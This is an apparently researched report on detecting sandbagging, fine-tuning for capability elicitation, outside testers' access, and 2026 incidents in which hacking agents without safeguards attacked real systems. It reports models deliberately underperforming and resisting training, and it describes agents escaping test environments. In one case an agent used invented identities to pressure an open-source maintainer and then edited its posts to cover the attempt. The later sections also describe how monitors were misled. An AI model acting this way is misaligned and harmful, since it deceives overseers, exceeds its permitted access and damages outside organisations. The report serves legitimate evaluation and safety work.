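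A later project, *TamperBench* (2026), collects such attacks in one toolkit and measures both how harmful a model becomes and how much general ability it keeps. The second measurement matters because an attack that damages a model's general ability can make the model look safe.

### The auditing game

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models were hiding capabilities. Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether people could work this out without being told. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which of them were sandbagging.

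Two models, Cedar and Oak, were altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar performed below its real ability on many tasks, and Oak did so only on hacking challenges in which it could use tools. The other three models did not underperform. The red team had given two of them strange habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, which made it look much bigger.

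The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also train the models. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | What it was | Before training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
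| Oak | Hid ability on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. (The rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model, and Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its confidence to meet them.)

Prompting misled the blue team more than anything else. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other instructions, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Honest models often improved as much as dishonest ones, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew, and the blue team concluded that only Cedar should be deployed.

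Internal probes did better. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, in this case to separate honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores for deception across many tasks. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and didn't work at all on Oak. The blue team couldn't tell which scores to trust and mostly ignored them.

Training gave the clearest evidence. For each task, the blue team took one correct answer from a Claude model and repeatedly trained the suspect model on it. Cedar's scores rose past the level it reached with its password, and the team changed its mind about Cedar. The team ran out of time to do the same for the hacking challenges. Training Oak on other tasks instead did not change its hacking score, so the team became less suspicious of Oak, which it had earlier flagged correctly.

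After the game, the researchers found that one hacking demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The recovery is therefore about 2.7, so most of the demonstration's gain came from something other than removing the lock. A tester without the password would have correctly suspected that Oak was hiding some ability but would have greatly overestimated how much.

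The honest models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Most of the models learned to play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, because their opponent always made the same moves and the demonstration showed a winning sequence. The blue team also reported each model's best test score across the stages of training, which would tend to produce some gain by luck alone.

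These false alarms matter more to someone trying to prove that a model is deceptive than to a tester who only wants to know the most a model can do. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and advise developers to train models on the tasks used in dangerous-capability tests.

The blue team also trained the models to comply with harmful requests, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing a helpful-only version. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither Cedar nor Oak recovered any hidden ability, and scores on most tasks went down. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had found that this kind of training could recover hidden abilities, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training examples much closer to the test questions. Developers also make their helpful-only models through a longer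 process than the blue team used. The result is a good reason to doubt that removing refusals will reveal abilities hidden in other ways, but it doesn't show that a developer's own helpful-only version would fail to reveal them.

### Locks that resist training

Later experiments have looked for the limits of using training to recover hidden abilities. Jang and colleagues built versions of the open model Qwen3-14B that underperformed on selected coding or biology tasks, then tried to recover the ability through reinforcement learning. This method can only strengthen good answers that a model produces, so a model can prevent the recovery by never producing them, which is called exploration hacking.

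On the coding tasks, the unaltered model passed about 65% of the tests and the locked one about 20%. The more strongly locked models stayed near 20% throughout reinforcement learning. On the biology questions, the same training improved an unaltered model, which showed that the procedure worked, but the locked model got worse. Greenblatt and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning because their locked models imitated weak models, which sometimes answered correctly.

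Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations still restored the biology ability after 10 updates and the coding ability after about 100. The researchers took the coding demonstrations from a smaller model and kept only its best work. This filtering probably explains why these demonstrations worked better than the unfiltered ones from Llama 7B. Testers may therefore be able to use demonstrations from a model less capable than the one under test, if someone can pick out the good answers.

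Fine-tuning can also fail if someone designs a model to defeat it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes one that it describes as "maximally robust to training-based elicitation". Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a model, so the result is mainly a warning about developers or attackers who set out to deceive an auditor.

Other researchers have tried to restore abilities without changing the weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes altering the internal activity of three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that its method works as well as fine-tuning, based on tests that included eleven password-locked models, though the method reached its limit with circuit breaking. It also needs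 about 40 matched pairs of honest and sandbagged responses. For the password-locked models, the honest responses came from using the password, which a real tester wouldn't have.

Probes have not become a dependable alternative. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that their accuracy varies between models and carries over poorly from one type of deception to another. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) describes one research team that found a weak internal signal in a sandbagging model but couldn't tell whether it came from the sandbagging or from the fine-tuning used to induce it, because the team had no honest model with matching training for comparison.

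### Does planted behaviour resemble the real thing?

These results may not apply to frontier models, because the researchers created the behaviour themselves by briefly training models to follow a simple rule. The largest of those models has 70 billion weights. A frontier model might hide an ability for reasons that depend on the situation in complicated ways, or might not hide abilities at all. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their models' strong performance may have been unusually easy to elicit, because they had trained the models to do well on the same tasks shortly beforehand.

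They tested part of this objection with tiny models that learned the lock from the start. These took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but still only a small number, which suggests the main results don't depend entirely on the lock being superficial. However, the tiny models had 18 million weights and only applied simple functions to short strings of numbers, so they are weak evidence about a model that can plan a network attack.

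Real sandbagging could be easier to catch than the planted kind, because a model that has to work out when and how to underperform might do so in its written reasoning, where a tester can read it. Cedar and Oak did not have to work this out, because the red team had trained the behaviour into them directly. But real sandbagging could also be harder to catch, because the model might adapt to a tester's methods, which Cedar and Oak could not do.

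Abilities can also be hidden in a model that isn't scheming. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some language models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a developer could cause hidden underperformance by accident, through shallow unlearning or through training that removes a model's explicit refusals but leaves it giving worse answers. This might be one reason the helpful-only GPT-5 did worse than the ordinary version on human pathogen questions. A tester with fine-tuning access could investigate by training both versions on a few correct answers and seeing whether the gap closed.

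Researchers who take deliberate sandbagging seriously reply that frontier models increasingly recognise tests. According to Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark have all produced text speculating that they were being evaluated. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found signs of this awareness 16% of the time in a model whose output never mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they have enough information about their situation.

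This is good evidence that a frontier model could know when to underperform, but much weaker evidence that any of them hides a dangerous skill, because Anthropic's results concern how models behave, not how much they can do. It also makes the success of fine-tuning less reassuring, because a model that can recognise a test may be able to recognise training too. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model could perform well on the training tasks, avoid any lasting change, and continue to underperform elsewhere.

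### Choosing between a helpful-only model and fine-tuning access

A helpful-only model is still the simplest way to deal with refusals, because the tester doesn't have to prepare any training data. These experiments don't count against that use, but they do make a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. A helpful-only model that fails a task may have the ability and fail for some reason other than refusal. Fine-tuning it on correct demonstrations of the task can often show whether the ability is there, so fine-tuning access is more valuable when a developer wants to claim that its model cannot do something dangerous.

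Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, as Bowen and colleagues showed, but it can't always replace a helpful-only version because it depends on good demonstrations of the right task. Training Oak on other subjects did not bring out its hidden hacking ability. For a weapons test, someone would have to write out the dangerous answers, and for a research project lasting months, nobody may be able to produce an example answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but Jang and colleagues' models resisted it.

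On this evidence, the best arrangement is to let testers fine-tune a helpful-only model. The tester can first measure how the model performs when it doesn't refuse, then train it on a few correct examples of any task where it does suspiciously badly. If a developer will grant only one kind of access, a helpful-only model suits a short test of tasks that the public version refuses, while fine-tuning suits a longer investigation of tasks for which the tester already has reliable answers.

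How much of the improvement from fine-tuning a tester should count also depends on the threat. A tester studying theft can count all of it, because a thief could train the model too. Someone prompting the public product can reach only abilities the model already has, so counting the whole gain would overstate the danger from that person, as Oak's 35 points show.

Unlike probes, fine-tuning doesn't require showing the tester the model's internals, so a developer can offer it through its own servers. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with this access could still learn security-critical details about harmful capabilities and ways around safeguards, which would help an attacker if they leaked. Fine-tuning also takes time. The blue team had 80 person-hours for training and still didn't reach the one demonstration that would have exposed Oak. An outside tester with a week's access would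 need to prepare its demonstrations and comparison models beforehand.

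## Fine-tuning frontier models: who was allowed to and what it added

Outside testers seem to get fine-tuning access much less often than they get helpful-only models. OpenAI's November 2025 account of what it gave GPT-5 testers doesn't mention fine-tuning. ARC Evals couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, and Google's testers couldn't fine-tune Gemini in 2024. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports from developers and testers for their January 2026 paper. The only evidence they cite of fine-tuning access is a 2023 OpenAI page titled "Fine-tuning".

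None of these accounts describes an outside tester fine-tuning an unreleased frontier model to measure its dangerous capabilities. It may still have happened, since testers have confidentiality agreements and a single line in a long system card is easy to miss. But Apollo Research's request for fine-tuning in May 2026 also suggests that such testing was not routine.

### What "fine-tuning access" can mean

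Most fine-tuning of closed models happens through commercial services. A customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on its own servers, and the customer uses that copy. By 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to, according to a policy brief from Stanford University's research institute HAI. If a service filters uploads, it rejects examples that look harmful. A tester can use a filtered service like any other customer and learn what other customers might do with it. But the filter is likely to reject the examples a weapons test needs, and the service normally covers only models the developer has already released.

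An unfiltered service accepts any data, as Google's did for Gemini 1.5. Either kind of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Public accounts of testing include several cases where outsiders fine-tuned released models without restrictions, but none where they did this to a closed model before its release.

The developer can also do the training itself and let outsiders choose what to train for, or test the result. The tester then needs no computing power or access to the training controls, but the results depend on how hard the developer tries. The closest documented example is OpenAI's work on its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. The outside testers METR and SecureBio commented on the training plan, OpenAI changed the training data partly in response, and SecureBio ran its own tests on a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned.

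### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all from OpenAI, trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it before the company decided whether to release it. They called this malicious fine-tuning and described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated the possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. The researchers objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would change.

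The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. To simulate this attacker, the team took a nearly finished copy of the larger of the two gpt-oss models and trained it with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They covered biology and hacking. They left out AI research because the model's ability to speed it up was far from a dangerous level, and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

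The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. The biology version practised searching the web and answering questions from public and private collections. Early experiments had shown that the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into protocols from the internet for gpt-oss to find. The hacking version practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden string. It could browse the web, except sites that published solutions.

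The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Task | Expert score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; the released version refused and scored 0% |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below that, but above the 63% of a strong individual expert |
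| ProtocolQA | Finding a serious error in a published protocol | 42% for the median expert | Below the median expert |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing errors in protocols that are not online | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the strong expert |
| Professional capture the flag | Hacking challenges kept out of the training | No expert score | Slightly better than before, within the margin of error |
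| Cyber range | Complete attacks on five simulated networks | No expert score | 0% without hints |

The model was better at writing about biological threats than at fixing a failing experiment, a weakness experts also saw in the helpful-only ChatGPT Agent. The team tried to raise the model's scores by having it answer each multiple-choice question many times and taking the most common answer, but this did not help.

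The extra training added almost nothing to gpt-oss's hacking ability. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as giving up too early, mishandling its tools or waiting on slow commands. Imitating successful solutions from a stronger model, and picking the best of several next steps, never added more than four percentage points.

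An attacker could also simply try many times. The team fitted a curve to the share of professional challenges that the model solved within k attempts:

share solved = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt. α is 1 if attempts are independent and lower if they tend to fail for the same reason, in which case each further attempt adds less. On this curve the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for weaknesses at home could make that many attempts, but someone inside a live company network probably couldn't, because hundreds of failures would risk alerting the defenders.

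### What the comparison models showed

OpenAI used these scores to judge whether the fine-tuned model reached "High" capability, the category OpenAI had applied to ChatGPT Agent. It also used them to judge whether publishing gpt-oss would give attackers much that they couldn't already download.

For the first question, the team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. In biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three biology tests. It also scored lower on hacking, although OpenAI reports a gap of only three percentage points on the professional challenges. On SecureBio's four question sets, the two models scored about the same on average. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio rated gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth in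 a wider assessment that included long design tasks and manual testing.

In SecureBio's later tests, the helpful-only o3 did worse than the ordinary one on human pathogen questions, one of the four sets. If the gpt-oss comparison used the same version, it made gpt-oss look closer to o3 than it was, which would have been an error on the side of caution.

For the second question, the team compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did best in biology, but usually by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it beat DeepSeek's model by about three to five points when both could browse. It was clearly ahead of all three models only on TroubleshootingBench, where the ordinary gpt-oss also clearly beat them.

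OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the Chinese models, so their scores understate what an attacker could do with them. This helps OpenAI's argument, because if an attacker could improve those models as well, gpt-oss would add even less to what was already available. But every developer in turn could argue that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and say that developers must also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

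They concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to biological risk without substantially advancing what models could do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, agreed that even the fine-tuned model was below High, and the company released the weights in August 2025.

In this case, fine-tuning revealed little that a helpful-only model would have missed. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool, so a tester with a helpful-only model and a web browser would have seen a large part of it. The specialist training was still useful, because the model kept failing to find errors in protocols even after the team had trained it directly on that task. That failure was much better evidence that the model lacked the ability than its original low score.

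Other models might respond differently. Gpt-oss had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, which leaves less for an attacker to add, whereas the models with planted abilities often gained a lot from very little training. The team also says it may have fallen short of the worst case because its training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, its tools were basic, and it didn't try putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text.

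### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the fine-tuning method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from an earlier trial on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and had a one-hour question session with the team. They did not run any of the training.

METR (2025) describes the limits of the exercise. OpenAI would consider only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

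- Check ProtocolQA more carefully. The older o3 had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the exception, so this test could decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated scores on an earlier version and reran all the models.
- Train on material more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors.
- Show whether more computing power at the time of the test raises scores. OpenAI did so for one test.
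- Spell out what the imagined attacker has and knows. OpenAI added this to the paper.
- Report refusals before and after training, separately from failures of ability. OpenAI published results for a version that had only had its refusals removed.
- Publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI did not.

On the last point, OpenAI first replied that it makes the decision through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. This is a serious gap, because readers can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 but not how close either model was to the thresholds.

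METR counts five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed. Its table shows eight of all 17 recommendations implemented, while OpenAI counts nine, perhaps because it included the partly addressed one. OpenAI was more willing to change its training and analysis than to add tests. By METR's count, it adopted five of seven suggestions on bringing out the model's ability and two of six on further evaluations. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers considered urgent.

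The review clearly improved the study but could not replace an independent run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledges that a review of methods can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. If OpenAI's training had contained a bug that limited the model's performance, METR would have had little chance of noticing. SecureBio's tests offered some protection because they let outsiders examine the trained model, but SecureBio could test only the version OpenAI had managed to produce.

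### Steven Adler's criticism

In April 2025, four months before the gpt-oss study, OpenAI faced criticism for doing too little of this work. The Financial Times reported, in an article reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025), that OpenAI had committed to building customised versions of its models to test for misuse, for example by training a model on specialised virology data and measuring how much help it could then give. According to the article, OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model, and had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after fine-tuning. The Decoder added that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o on one biological task and none for newer models.

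Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the case at greater length in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025). He praised OpenAI as the only company to have committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, but found little public evidence that it was keeping the commitment. He thought all the leading companies should run such tests and were underestimating the risks without them. He also proposed intermediate improvements for companies unable or unwilling to run them.

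One reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the developer releases the model, because users keep building better tools around it. Someone replied that this was true, but pointed out that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

In reply, OpenAI told the Financial Times that there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning. It said it was confident that its methods were the best it could manage, and that it was open about them in its reports. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". People familiar with such tests told the newspaper that they were expensive, because a company has to hire experts, build datasets, and set aside engineers and computing power.

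There is no standard method for fine-tuning a model, so two teams could fine-tune the same one and get different scores. The gpt-oss study involved dozens of choices about data and method. The lack of a standard is a reason to publish the method along with the result, but it doesn't explain why there was no result for the newer models.

Within days OpenAI revised the *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on testing for dangerous capabilities. Adler objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Fortune (2025). He was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated the policy, which he noted it wasn't strictly required to do.

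The gpt-oss study partly answers him. OpenAI ran and published a detailed test of the kind he wanted, but on an open-weight model that was weaker than its best closed ones. It had also tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, a closed model, and showed the reviewers the transcripts. For o4-mini, the published paper contains only a narrower comparison, in which the team removed the model's refusals to check whether filtering biology texts out of gpt-oss's training had made a difference, and found that it had made little. The public therefore still can't see how dangerous malicious fine-tuning could make a closed model of that generation.

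### Could outsiders do this work?

OpenAI said it invited reviewers instead of independent testers because worst-case fine-tuning needs infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". It argued that outsiders working alone probably couldn't have learned much about the worst case, and that it made more sense for them to check OpenAI's work than to repeat it. UK AISI, by contrast, had included an interface for fine-tuning among its requirements for independent evaluation in October 2024.

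OpenAI is right about the experiment it ran, since few nonprofits could spend a million dollars on computing time for one model and none has OpenAI's training system. But AISI was asking for an interface, which would let testers use the developer's infrastructure. If the equipment is rare, that is a reason to share access to it. Expertise is harder to share, but a government institute can hire experts more easily than a small charity can.

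OpenAI's argument also covers only one use of fine-tuning, which is estimating the most that a rich attacker could achieve. That does take a large effort. But the experiments on smaller models showed that training away refusals, or checking whether a suspiciously low score conceals an ability, can take very little, so a tester could do either through a modest service. OpenAI also holds that an attacker might have the means to do training on that larger scale while independent testers do not. These claims are in some tension, though both could be true if the attacker were a state or a large criminal group. If such attackers exist, governments have a good reason to give their own testers the same means.

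### Is unfiltered fine-tuning already "state of the art"?

Charnock and colleagues place unfiltered fine-tuning in the middle of their three levels of access. They match this level to what the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls the "state of the art", meaning the forefront of research, governance and technology.

The claim is poorly supported as a description of what testers receive. The team cites a 2023 OpenAI page that appears to describe the company's ordinary service for customers. That is evidence that people outside OpenAI could fine-tune some of its models, but not that testers could do so without filters or before release. Elsewhere, the team ranks full white-box access above the state of the art because outside evaluators have not yet tried it on closed models. By that stricter standard, unfiltered fine-tuning of an unreleased model would also need at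 least one documented trial to count as state of the art.

The claim is much stronger as a description of research, since fine-tuning has repeatedly exposed abilities that prompting missed. The team also acknowledges that it had only public information and that its levels may not match what companies provide in private. The safest reading is that unfiltered fine-tuning is an established research method, but that developers have not been shown to offer it to outside testers.

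Charnock and colleagues acknowledge several risks besides leaks of training data and of ways around safeguards. A dishonest tester could misuse the model directly, for instance to get help with a cyberattack, and news of alarming behaviour could damage the developer's reputation. Testers who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. And someone at the developer has to set up and supervise the access, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

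Some of the risks people associate with deeper access have little to do with fine-tuning. For example, outsiders can work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to each word, but a developer can offer fine-tuning without revealing those probabilities. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that close automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and confidentiality agreements. With such precautions, they think their middle level of access is unlikely to pose significant security risks and is feasible for developers to offer today.

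That seems plausible for hacking tests that use public challenges, but less so for biology, where the training examples could themselves be dangerous. A file of correct answers to weapons questions would be useful to an attacker even without the model. For a similar reason, Wallace and colleagues kept their fine-tuned weights private and described their method only in outline.

Training on the developer's servers also exposes the tester's material to the developer. AISI asked companies not to log its tests because of this same problem. OpenAI says it offers testers "zero-data retention where needed", but a fine-tuning service has to hold the examples at least until training ends. A tester would therefore have to either trust the developer to delete the examples and the model trained on them, or keep its best questions out of the training set and use them only for the final test.

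## Incidents during tests with safeguards switched off

In 2026, models running without their hacking filters acted against people and organisations outside the tests, both at UK AISI and in test environments that Irregular had built. This is a more immediate danger than the risk that a tester with deep access might leak dangerous material.

### UK AISI's tests in July 2026

AISI was comparing a new simulated computer network with an existing one. In 122 runs, it had seven models try to break into the networks and find a hidden piece of data. The developers' hacking classifiers were off, as usual, and AISI gave the models open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

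In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

These figures are a poor basis for comparing the two models because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that another company's agent had left publicly accessible.

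In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents, and only narrowly.

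Faulty instructions led some of the agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the permitted limits. This may have encouraged them to look elsewhere, but others behaved the same way with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI hadn't thought this clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which implies that these models still had that training. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood their actions were real.

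The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Within about an hour, the team stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the test itself.

In August AISI announced that it was tightening network controls for its hacking tests and building live monitoring that could block an agent's actions. It was also adding checks that each task could be solved as intended, and auditing past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. On 1 October, two months after the incident, AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which described the changes it had made and the work that remained.

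OpenAI replied that the conditions "did not reflect ordinary deployment", and AISI agreed. That is true of the products the general public uses, but it is less reassuring about Anthropic's vetted partners, who also run Mythos 5 without hacking safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A partner checking its own software is unlikely to give the model a near-impossible break-in to complete, but it lacks the classifiers as a backup if something goes wrong.

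### The tests that Irregular built

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents, and the company found a fourth in August. All four happened in environments built by the same partner, which Anthropic named in July as Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

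These incidents did more damage than AISI's. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

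OpenAI reported that one of its models had also exploited a real website during an Irregular test, again because the site shared a name with a fictional target. A Meta model compromised an outside organisation during testing by Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the models' actions to internet access that the company had not meant to provide.

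| Test | Model | Hacking safeguards | Safety training | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Classifiers off | Apparently kept | Open on purpose |
| Irregular and Anthropic, disclosed July 2026 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | Classifiers and monitoring off | Kept | Open by mistake |
| Irregular and Anthropic, January 2026 | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Off | Not stated | Open by mistake |
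| Irregular and OpenAI, disclosed August 2026 | OpenAI model | Reduced; details not stated | Not stated | Open by mistake |
| Irregular and Meta, reported August 2026 | Meta model | Not established | Not established | Open by mistake |

In July Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. By September it no longer held this view. Anthropic (2026) reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, editing the evidence the model saw each time. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, although it more readily acknowledged that it might cause harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

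Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to its models' recklessness in pursuing tasks and their biased reasoning, in which they interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue. Opus 4.7 showed the recklessness more plainly. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

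### What would have prevented the harm

The missing classifiers mattered. AISI's technical report lists the disabled safeguards among five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Anthropic later ran the classifiers from three of its released models over the records of its three main incidents. Every classifier triggered near the start, on the instructions, because these described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored the models' actions without the instructions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns. A single flag is enough to end a session.

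But if a classifier blocks the exercise as soon as the model gets its instructions, the tester learns nothing. Cutting off internet access would have kept the models away from real systems and let the tests continue. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Poor containment was therefore the main failing in Irregular's tests, and developers can fix it while still giving testers models without safeguards.

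AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Its reason for providing access was sound, since a test without internet access may understate what an attacker with ordinary online tools could do. A tester could keep some of that realism by allowing access only to approved sites.

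In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A tester with a very capable model therefore needs another defence besides isolation, and this is a reason not to supply versions without safeguards to organisations that can't provide one.

Live monitoring could be that second defence. Anthropic tested a filter from its coding product that checks each action before the model takes it. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled it too. Anthropic has since built live monitors to detect escapes and reports that they catch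 this behaviour reliably.

The models' own safety training did not prevent the harm either. Anthropic says the three models in its July account were not helpful-only versions, and no developer or tester has reported a helpful-only model in any of the other incidents. The incidents are therefore evidence about safeguards-off access, but they provide little direct evidence about helpful-only models. A model with less safety training might be more reckless in the same situation, so a tester would be wise to contain it at least as strictly.

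The tests also showed how reckless Mythos 5 could be. Anthropic's pre-release audits had missed this, partly because Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether it was real. If the classifiers had been on, they would have ended these sessions before the model behaved this way. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its pre-release tests.

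### Rerunning the attacks in simulation

Anthropic studied the same behaviour without endangering anyone by rebuilding the Mythos 5 incident as a simulated hacking exercise. The exercise had no solution within its limits, and another AI model played the outside world. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the model running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

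AISI built its own simulation and tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the hacking classifiers off. Nobody asked either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol to attack software outside the permitted targets, but Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

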